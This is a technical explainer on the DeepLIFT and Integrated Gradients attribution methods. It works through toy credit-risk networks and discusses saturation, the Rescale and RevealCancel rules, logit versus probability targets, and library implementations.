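# DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and their use on deep networks for tabular financial data

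## Feature attribution and why a plain gradient is not enough

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each compares the network's output for one input with its output for a chosen comparison case, then divides the difference among the input features, giving each feature one number. Researchers at Stanford University developed DeepLIFT, and researchers at Google developed Integrated Gradients. Both groups released preprints in 2016 and full papers in 2017, with demonstrations on images, text, molecules and DNA. The methods are now also used in finance, where networks score loan applicants and transactions from rows of a table, with features such as income, missed payments and account type. Judging whether they work as well there requires knowing what they compute and which faults their designers set out to fix.

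### Networks, logits and a toy example

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable constants. Its input is a list of numbers, here an applicant's record. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding into the next, and the last layer outputs a score. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the scores fit past cases, then leaves them fixed.

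If the network has to output a probability, a final function converts its score, called the logit, to a value between 0 and 1. This function is the sigmoid for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, and the softmax for a choice among several classes. With the sigmoid, a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95.

The following risk network is invented, and small enough to check by hand:

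z = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1)

Here x1 is the number of recent credit inquiries, x2 is the number of missed payments, and z is the risk score, which serves as the logit. The first inquiry is not counted, and the score is above 0 only when the remaining inquiries plus the missed payments exceed 1. For an applicant with three inquiries and two missed payments, the inner unit gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the outer unit gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Someone with no inquiries and no missed payments scores 0. How much of the applicant's score of 3 comes from the inquiries, and how much from the missed payments?

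### Gradients, contributions and baselines

The obvious tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is its coefficient, which analysts have long inspected, so it is natural to inspect gradients in deep networks too. Gradients also take little compute, since the backward pass used in training yields them for all features at once.

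A gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the sum in investment A plus 10 times the sum in investment B. If the person invests $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, the gradient for B is nearly ten times that for A, yet A accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and B for only $10,000. The gradients show where the next dollar would add the most, while multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows where the $115,000 came from. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks what to change needs different numbers from one who asks why the score was high.

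An attribution is the second kind of number, a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the full Integrated Gradients paper, defines it for a network F, an input x and a baseline input x′ as a list (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x) relative to the baseline. The paper includes a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A network has no setting for "absent", so someone has to choose a full set of input values to represent it. For images, this is usually a black image.

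The DeepLIFT papers call the baseline the reference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" That question is hard to answer for a row of financial data. In the toy example, the baseline is (0, 0), a clean record.

Once there is a baseline, one can demand that the books balance:

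a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is completeness, which the DeepLIFT papers call summation-to-delta and game theorists call efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when someone uses the model's output as a number, not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features. For the toy applicant, completeness requires the two attribution scores to add up to 3, but it does not determine how that total is split. Scores of 3 and 0 would satisfy it, and so would 1 and 2.

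Attribution scores also depend on whether the method explains the logit or the probability. Suppose a logit is the sum of two inputs, both 0 at the baseline, so that the baseline probability is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the probability is practically 1, and the first input gets the whole difference of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so each gets 0.25. The first input has doubled, but its score has halved. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit, where the first input's score would rise from 50 to 100. The Google group defined Integrated Gradients for outputs between 0 and 1 and applied it to softmax scores for images. Two sets of scores for the same applicant can therefore differ only because they explain different outputs.

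### From saliency maps to the two methods

Gradient explanations began outside image recognition. According to the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), scientists had long used squared gradients as importance scores in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of which chemicals cause mutations. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained individual decisions by the gradient of the predicted probability. They tested this on handwritten digits, 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, and 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Of the ten substructures in the data that chemists already knew to promote mutations, nine had mostly positive gradients. The iris and chemical data were tables, but the models were not deep networks.

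For deep networks, this work starts with Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed, for a given photograph, the absolute gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. A saliency map displays these values as a picture. They argued that near any one image the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are given by the gradient. The maps carried information about where objects were. By cutting out the highlighted regions, the group located objects in a public competition with a 46.4% error rate without training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner, who did train on them.

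An absolute gradient doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, or how large the pixel's value is. Multiplying the signed gradient by the input value restores both pieces of information. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that this product, gradient × input, gave much better maps. It approximates how the output would change if the input were set to zero, so it implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros.

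That preprint, from May 2016, was also the first description of DeepLIFT, and the group tested the method on both photographs and DNA. For the DNA test, they trained a network to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occurred together in strings of 200 letters. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. Part of the team came from genetics departments, and the 2017 paper again includes tests on DNA, so it is only partly right to call DeepLIFT an image method.

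In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the November 2016 preprint on Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan worked mainly with an image network, but also with a language model and a drug-screening network whose features were categorical. The full papers on DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients appeared in the proceedings of the same machine learning conference in 2017. Each included criticisms of the other's method, but the two groups agreed on what was wrong with plain gradients.

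### Saturation

The standard example, from the Sundararajan group's 2017 paper, has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A function of one feature x can be 0 at the baseline x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 1, and stay at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient × input give the feature a score of zero, even though the feature alone moved the output from 0 to 1. The gradient is said to saturate when the function has levelled off at the input.

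The gradient can understate a feature's importance even where the function is not perfectly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a smooth curve whose output rises by about 0.993 between baseline and input, while the gradient at the input is only about 0.034. Deleting features one at a time and measuring the change in output does not solve the problem either. Shrikumar and colleagues consider two inputs, either of which is enough to bring the output to its maximum. When both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so deletion gives each of them zero importance. A fraud detector with two redundant warning signs would behave the same way.

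In the 2016 Google preprint, the group tested for saturation in practice by dimming thirty random photographs to black, then raising the brightness of each step by step to its full value while recording the score of the top class. The score flattened out for every photograph, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The softmax alone does not explain this. The scores before it also flattened, as did the activity of the intermediate layers, so explaining the logit does not solve the problem by itself.

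The network classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the group blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so those pixels were not needed for the prediction. The group guessed that gradients flatten only after a network has learned its features well, when an input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, gradients should be least informative for the clearest cases, such as an applicant whom the network rejects with near certainty.

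Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that their method gives no meaningful information where the predicted probability is flat. Newer architectures still have this problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of the internal circuits of language models, uses a variant of Integrated Gradients because saturation makes the plain gradient unreliable.

Comparing the input with a baseline avoids this problem. In the example, the output differs from its baseline value by 1, and a complete method must attribute all of that difference to the only feature. DeepLIFT does this by passing finite differences, instead of gradients, back through the network. Integrated Gradients does it by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

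*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that Integrated Gradients can still give a feature zero when the output is flat along the path from baseline to input, even though the feature matters nearby. In the toy network, for example, an applicant with one inquiry and one missed payment scores 0, the same as the baseline, but one more missed payment would raise the score to 1. This seems to me more a limit of what the method measures than an error, because it divides the change in output from the baseline among the features, and here the output has not changed. But a lender can't use an attribution to learn how close an applicant is to trouble.

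### Thresholding, and the toy applicant's scores

Besides missing important features when a network saturates, gradient-based scores can exaggerate a feature's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this using a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is 0 up to x = 10 and x − 10 beyond it. Just below 10, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0. Just above 10, the gradient is 1 and the score jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output is barely above 0. The difference is the bias's contribution of −10, which a list of feature scores omits. With a baseline of 0, a complete method would give x a score equal to the small change in output.

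This happened in their DNA experiments. As the match between a stretch of DNA and a known pattern improved, gradient × input scores jumped at a certain match strength and were then nearly the same for good and excellent matches, while weak matches could receive large scores. On handwritten digits, however, gradient × input did about as well as Integrated Gradients, from which the group inferred that neither defect is common there. How much it helps to correct these defects depends on the network and the data, and a network trained on tabular data could resemble either case.

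The toy risk network has two thresholds of this kind. At the applicant's values (3, 2), both ReLUs are active and each feature has a gradient of 1. Gradient × input therefore attributes 3 to the inquiries and 2 to the missed payments, for a total of 5, but the output rose by only 3.

The surplus of 2 comes from the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a ReLU network's output equals the sum of gradient × input over its features plus the sum of gradient × bias over its biases. The toy network has two biases of −1, each with a gradient of 1, so its output is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Without biases, gradient × input would be complete for any ReLU network against a baseline of zero.

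Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the bias terms alongside the feature scores, without using a baseline. In the saturated example above, their method attributes the output of 1 to the constant 1 in the formula and nothing to x. The feature scores and bias terms add up exactly to the output, but it is hard to see how a loan applicant could use them, since "minus 2 points for the network's internal constants" is not a reason anyone can act on or dispute.

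Srinivas and Fleuret also show that giving up the plain gradient has a drawback. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and one might want the scores to depend only on the piece that contains the input, as the gradient does. They prove that no method with one score per feature can guarantee both this and completeness. In their example, the output rises three times as fast with the first feature as with the second when both exceed 1, and three times as fast with the second as with the first when both are below 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), so the ranking flips although the gradient is the same at both points. They call this counter-intuitive, but the scores correctly describe how the output changed from its baseline value, because two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in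 the region where the output rises faster with the second feature.

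## How DeepLIFT passes differences back through a network

For the toy applicant with three inquiries and two missed payments, gradient × input gives scores of 3 and 2, which add up to 5, although the risk score rose by only 3. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to the actual rise. It does this by comparing every unit in the network, not just the output, with its value at the baseline.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

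DeepLIFT first runs the network forward twice, once on the baseline and once on the applicant, and records the value of every unit in both runs. Shrikumar and colleagues write Δt for the value of unit t at the input minus its value at the baseline. The baseline input determines the baseline values of the internal units, so nobody has to choose them.

In the toy network, it helps to separate each ReLU from the sum that feeds it:

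p = x1 − 1, h = ReLU(p), q = h + x2 − 1, z = ReLU(q)

| Quantity | Baseline | Applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (inquiries) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 (missed payments) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| p | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| q | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| z (risk score) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

DeepLIFT then divides each unit's difference among the unit's immediate inputs. The part of Δt that it attributes to an input x is the contribution C(x, t), and the contributions of all inputs to t have to add up to Δt. Completeness therefore holds at every step and not only for the network as a whole. Dividing a contribution by the input's own difference gives the multiplier:

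m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it describes the whole step from baseline to input instead of an infinitesimal one. Its numerator is the input's share of the change in t. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, instead defines the multiplier as the whole change in the next unit divided by the change in one input. That is correct only for a unit with a single input. With two inputs, each would receive the entire change, and their contributions would add up to twice the actual change.

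Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients. If the inputs affect z only through a layer of units y1, y2, and so on, then

m(xi, z) = Σj m(xi, yj) · m(yj, z)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. Multiplying both sides by Δxi and summing over the inputs shows that it preserves completeness. For each yj, the terms Δxi · m(xi, yj) are the inputs' contributions to yj, so they add up to Δyj. This leaves the sum of Δyj · m(yj, z) over all yj, which is Δz.

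The backward pass starts at the output with a multiplier of 1 and works back layer by layer, as in training. At the input layer, DeepLIFT multiplies each feature's multiplier by the feature's difference from the baseline to get the feature's score. One backward pass scores all the features, whereas deleting features one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

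The chain rule needs a multiplier for every kind of step in the network. Weighted sums are the easy case. If y = b + Σi wi · xi, the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels:

Δy = Σi wi · Δxi

The Linear rule gives each input a contribution of wi · Δxi, so the multiplier is the weight wi. Biases never receive a score, but they affect the features' scores because they determine where each ReLU switches on.

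Using the weight as the multiplier causes a problem with categories. Tables often encode a category such as account type as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's type and 0 in the others. Because exactly one of the columns is 1, adding 5 to every weight in the group and subtracting 5 from the bias does not change the network's output for any real applicant. But it raises the active column's contribution by 5 against a baseline of all zeros. DNA networks encode letters in the same way, and in their 2016 preprint Shrikumar and colleagues recommended subtracting the group's mean weight from each weight and adding it to the bias. This keeps the outputs the same for real inputs and makes a row of zeros stand for the average over all categories.

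The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. All of the change in y = f(x) must come from x, so there is no choice about the multiplier:

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

All the weights in the toy network are 1. The top ReLU turns a change of 4 into a change of 3, so its multiplier is 3/4. The inner ReLU turns a change of 3 into a change of 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. Missed payments pass only through the top unit and score 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Inquiries pass through both units and score 3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1.5. The scores add up to 3, the change in the output, so completeness holds. DeepLIFT avoids the surplus of gradient × input because each multiplier is an average over the whole step from the baseline, including the part where the ReLU was inactive.

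The same arithmetic corrects the scores in the earlier examples. When a ReLU has a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1, its output is 0.1 and its multiplier is 0.1/10.1, so the input gets a score of 0.1, compared with 10.1 under gradient × input. In the example of two redundant warning signs, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) and both signs equal 1. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each sign gets a score of 0.5 instead of 0.

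In a ReLU network with a baseline of zeros, Rescale and gradient × input differ only because of biases. Without biases, every unit is 0 at the baseline, so the ratio Δy/Δx is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, just like the gradient. In 2016 the group attributed DeepLIFT's better results to real networks often having nonzero biases.

If the input to a ReLU or sigmoid is the same in both runs, Δy/Δx is 0/0, and if the difference is tiny, rounding errors can make the ratio very inaccurate. As Δx shrinks, the ratio approaches the gradient of f at the baseline, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead in both cases. Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, uses the gradient when the difference is below 10⁻¹⁰.

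A unit's multiplier can affect feature scores even when the unit's input has not changed. Suppose one feature raises the input by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Their contributions cancel whatever the multiplier is, so completeness does not determine it. With a multiplier of 0, both features score 0 through this unit. If the multiplier is the gradient, and the gradient is 1, they score +2 and −2, which is more informative.

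### Opposing inputs and the RevealCancel rule

For functions of one input, such as the ReLU, the 2016 preprint had only the ratio Δy/Δx that became the Rescale rule. By 2017 the group had found a case that Rescale handles badly: a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. A network can compute this minimum with one ReLU:

min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

A lender might set a credit limit at the smaller of the amount the applicant's income supports, i1, and the amount the collateral supports, i2. A network can compute this as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). With i1 = 3, i2 = 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), the limit is 1. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 at the baseline to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Income therefore contributes 3 to the ReLU and collateral contributes −1. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, income scores 3 − 3 = 0 and collateral scores 0 − (−1) = 1.

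Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because both inputs are relevant. They point out that gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also assign everything to one input here. The attribution is supposed to explain how the limit rose from 0 to 1, and collateral without income would have left it at 0. Assigning everything to collateral instead describes what would change the limit now, since collateral is the binding constraint and more income would not raise the limit.

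Rescale also has a practical problem. It removes the jump in the earlier example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, but its scores can still jump when an input changes slightly. If i2 stays at 1 and i1 falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the scores for i1 and i2 jump from 0 and 1 to 0.99 and 0, while the limit barely moves. This happens because the ReLU's input is exactly 0 at the baseline, where its gradient is discontinuous, so a slight change in income switches the multiplier from 1 to 0.

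The RevealCancel rule deals with this by keeping increases and decreases apart. It splits the change in a ReLU's input into a positive part Δx⁺, the sum of all contributions that raise it, and a negative part Δx⁻, the sum of all that lower it. Then it calculates the effect of each part on the output twice, once before and once after adding the other part, and takes the average. With x′ for the value at the baseline:

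Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x′ + Δx⁺) − f(x′)] + ½ [f(x′ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x′ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x′ + Δx⁻) − f(x′)] + ½ [f(x′ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x′ + Δx⁺)]

The two parts have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. Under Rescale both would equal Δy/Δx.

In the credit limit example, Δx⁺ is 3, from income, and Δx⁻ is −1, from collateral. Adding income first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. Adding it after collateral raises the output from 0 to 2, because the input rises from −1 to 2. Income's average contribution to the output is therefore 2.5. Adding collateral first leaves the output at 0, and adding it after income lowers the output from 3 to 2, so its average contribution is −0.5. Together, these contributions equal the ReLU's change of 2. Income scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and collateral scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. In general, each input scores half the minimum, and the scores no longer jump when i1 crosses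 i2.

To keep the signs apart, the Linear rule also puts each term wi · Δxi into the positive or negative part of Δy according to its sign. If an input's positive and negative parts cancel, Δxi = 0 and the term has no sign, so the rule applies half the weight towards the positive part of Δy and half towards the negative part. Otherwise the backward pass would lose the opposing influences earlier in the network, which RevealCancel is meant to find.

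For the toy applicant, both rules assign 1.5 to each feature, because both features lie above the baseline and every weight is positive. The choice of rule matters when some inputs push a unit up and others push it down. That should be common in a credit network, because most applicants are above an average baseline on some features and below it on others, and trained networks have weights of both signs. But RevealCancel separates contributions only by sign, so features that push a unit in the same direction still share their part of the change in proportion to their contributions.

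RevealCancel is not always preferable. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −2, so it outputs more than 0 only when the sum of its inputs exceeds 2. At the baseline that sum is 0. For the applicant, one feature adds 3 and another subtracts 2, so the sum is 1 and the output stays at 0. Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes +0.5 back to the first feature and −0.5 to the second, because the first feature alone would have raised the output to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale if sums below the threshold are just noise, because it suppresses them. If the second feature really did prevent the unit from responding, RevealCancel is better. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so choosing between the rules requires some idea of what the unit detects.

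### Explaining the logit or the probability

DeepLIFT can start its backward pass at the probability or at the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues choose the logit because, as in the earlier example, a feature's probability score shrinks when another feature also pushes the logit up. Their paper misprints the output in that example as close to 0 when both inputs are 100. It should be close to 1, because the sigmoid of 200 is practically 1 and the two scores can be 0.25 each only with that output.

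The same effect appears in the toy network at moderate values when we compare the applicant who has three inquiries and two missed payments to someone who has four of each and a risk score of 6.

| Score for inquiries | Applicant (3, 2) | Applicant (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the logit | 1.5 | 2.57 |
| Explaining the probability | 0.226 | 0.213 |

The second applicant has more inquiries, which add more to the logit than the first applicant's do, but the inquiries get a lower score when DeepLIFT explains the probability. A lender who used these scores to compare applicants, or averaged them over a portfolio, would understate the effect of the features that drive the riskiest cases.

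The choice matters less for a single applicant because, under Rescale, passing through the sigmoid multiplies every feature's score by the same number, so their order and proportions stay the same. RevealCancel can change both because it can apply different multipliers to positive and negative contributions.

With more than two classes, logits have a problem of their own. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises all of them equally has no effect on any probability, but still receives a large score for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract from each class's contribution the mean over all n classes:

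C′(x, ci) = C(x, ci) − (1/n) Σj C(x, cj)

Suppose a network sorts loans into repaid, late and defaulted, and a feature contributes 2, 2 and 5 to the three logits. Subtracting the mean, 3, gives adjusted scores of −1, −1 and 2. The 2016 preprint gets the same result by subtracting the mean across classes from the last layer's weights before running DeepLIFT.

Credit networks sometimes use a softmax with two outputs, repaid and defaulted, instead of a single sigmoid. If a feature contributes 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second, its adjusted scores are −1 and 1. But the log-odds of default, which is the second logit minus the first, rises by 2. The feature would have a score of 2 in a sigmoid network with the same probabilities. Adjusted scores from a two-output network are therefore half the size of scores from the equivalent one-output network, which matters when comparing models.

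### The 2017 experiments

The group tested the rules on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. For the digits, they trained a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, and one fully connected layer. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8 and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or 20% of the image. They measured how far this moved the log-odds from 8 towards 3.

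Across 1,000 images, erasing the pixels selected by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than erasing those selected by gradient × input, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because telling two digits apart requires knowing which pixels count against a class. The test suits methods with a baseline of zeros, because their scores describe the effect of changing a pixel to 0, which is how the test erases it.

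The DNA experiment used constructed data, so the right answer was known. Each string had 200 random letters, with up to three copies inserted of each of the patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. A quarter of the strings contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both patterns were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was. The baseline gave each position the average frequencies of the four letters.

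A good method should give TAL1 patterns high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task. On the task that requires both patterns, it should give both high scores, and higher ones when they occur together. Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task and did not score the patterns higher when they occurred together. The task that requires both patterns resembles the credit limit example, because neither pattern is enough without the other. On this task, Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale everywhere sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less even though both patterns were present, but RevealCancel never did.

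The best combination here was RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, which gave less noisy scores than RevealCancel in every layer. The group attributes this to convolutional units acting as pattern detectors, so the input to an inactive unit may be only noise.

RevealCancel throughout was best for digits, and the mixture was best for DNA. These are the inventors' own tests, with one network for each kind of data, so they don't show which rule is best in general. But in both experiments the fully connected layer did better with RevealCancel. A standard network for tabular data consists entirely of fully connected layers, so the results favour RevealCancel there, if they carry over at all. The units in its first layers might act as detectors, though, and then the noise argument for Rescale would apply to them.

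### What the software computes

Most people who use DeepLIFT today run it without RevealCancel. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation page says that the library supports only the Rescale rule and that RevealCancel will come in "later releases". The inventors say in the notes to the original software, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, that two other popular implementations, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP, also lack the rule. For the network types in the 2017 paper, both compute the same thing as DeepLIFT with Rescale, though DeepSHAP, which is part of the SHAP library, averages the scores over many baselines.

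These libraries reuse the backward pass that PyTorch or TensorFlow already provides for training, and replace the gradient of each nonlinear function with the ratio Δy/Δx. Captum, for example, runs the input and the baseline through the network in one batch, so that it has both values when it computes the ratio. Reusing the backward pass takes little code and works for many kinds of networks. But an ordinary backward pass carries one number per unit, while RevealCancel needs two multipliers and the positive and negative parts of each unit's input. DeepLIFT's inventors say that the rule is not easy to implement by overriding gradients.

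DeepLIFT's own software offers both the Rescale and RevealCancel rules, and its genomics setting uses the mixture of the two that worked best on DNA. However, its developers tested the current version with TensorFlow 1.14, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates the last change to April 2022. The R package innsight is a more practical choice for tables. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes how it handles tables, images and combinations of the two. The package uses Rescale by default, but users can select RevealCancel, and a 2026 copy of its manual page, *DeepLift*, still lists both.

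Without RevealCancel, DeepLIFT differs much less from Integrated Gradients. Kundaje Lab's notes quote independent researchers who found a very high correlation between Rescale scores and Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT's inventors have seen the same in their own work. The remaining advantage is speed, which Captum's documentation gives as the reason to prefer DeepLIFT for large data sets.

The packages also differ in which output they explain. By default, the original DeepLIFT software starts from the logit, and innsight leaves out the last activation function. Captum explains whatever the model returns, which is class probabilities in the example on its documentation page. A bank that copied the example would get contribution scores for probabilities, which Shrikumar and colleagues advise against.

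The way a programmer writes a function can change the scores. If the code calls PyTorch's built-in minimum function on the two inputs, Captum applies a special rule that averages over the order of the inputs, and the scores in the credit limit example are 0.5 and 0.5. If the code computes the same minimum with a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale, and the scores are 0 and 1. This violates implementation invariance, the property that networks with equal outputs receive equal attributions.

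Captum can report the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. This check is useful because libraries like Captum apply Rescale only to a fixed list of functions. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* warns that they give incorrect scores for networks with nonlinear layers that are not on the list. The check will usually reveal such an error. It can't help with the choice of rule, because scores of 0 and 1 add up to the credit limit of 1, and so do scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

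## How Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path

DeepLIFT applies its rules unit by unit, so its scores for the credit limit depend on how a programmer codes the minimum. Integrated Gradients uses only the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so it gives income a score of 0 and collateral a score of 1 with either version of the code.

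### A straight line from baseline to applicant

Integrated Gradients moves all features together from their baseline values to their actual values, each at a constant speed. The point on the path is x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. For the toy applicant, the halfway point is 1.5 inquiries and one missed payment. No real applicant has 1.5 inquiries, but the network can still compute an output at that point.

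A feature's score is its average gradient along this line, multiplied by its total change:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

Here F is the network's output. The integral is the average gradient along the line because α runs from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zeros, gradient × input differs only in using the gradient at the input instead of this average.

In the toy network, the path is (3α, 2α). The inner ReLU switches on at α = 1/3, when the number of inquiries reaches 1, and the outer one switches on at α = 0.4. The output and both gradients are 0 until α = 0.4. After that, the output is 5α − 2 and both gradients are 1, so each gradient averages 0.6 over the whole path. The attributions are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for inquiries and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for missed payments.

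| Method | Inquiries | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

DeepLIFT splits the credit differently because it averages over each ReLU separately. Its multiplier for the outer ReLU is 3/4, the share of the rise in that unit's input that lies above zero. But the input rises faster once inquiries start to count, so it is positive for only 0.6 of the path, and Integrated Gradients gives missed payments less credit than DeepLIFT does. For inquiries, DeepLIFT's two multipliers combine to 1/2, while Integrated Gradients again uses 0.6 because the inner ReLU is on whenever the outer one is.

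### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. In the toy network, g has a slope of 5 for the last 0.6 of the path, so both sides equal 5 × 0.6 = 3.

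The proof requires the output to be continuous everywhere, and its partial derivatives to be continuous except on a set of points with no volume, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling (which takes the maximum or average of neighbouring units) meet these conditions. A lender's final decision does not, so Integrated Gradients can explain the risk score but not the cut-off decision. For example, if the lender rejects everyone with a score above 2, the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at that cut-off and its gradient is 0 everywhere else. The attributions would then add up to 0 even when the decision changes along the path.

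Strictly, the condition should apply to the line, because a line has no volume either and could lie entirely inside the excluded set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore assumes that the function is differentiable along the path. Suppose a credit limit is the smaller of the amounts supported by income (i1) and collateral (i2), both amounts are 2, and the baseline is (0, 0). The two amounts are equal along the whole line, where the minimum has a kink, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it. PyTorch treats the gradient of a ReLU at 0 as 0. If the code computes the limit as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2), income scores 2 and collateral scores 0. Swapping the two inputs in the code swaps the scores. The scores add up to 2 either way, but here they do depend on how the function is coded. Such ties are probably more common among columns of small whole numbers than among pixels.

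### Approximating the average

For most networks there is no convenient formula for the integral, so software averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) Σk ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xi, for k = 1, …, m

With four steps, the points on the toy path are α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both gradients are 0 at the first point and 1 at the other three, so their average is 0.75 instead of 0.6. The scores are then 2.25 and 1.5, which add up to 3.75. The output rose by only 3, so there is a completeness gap of 0.75, which shows the error in the scores.

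Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this gap and take more steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The number of steps varies just as widely in later work. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the output change among routes through an image network, the gap was below 1% with 8 steps.

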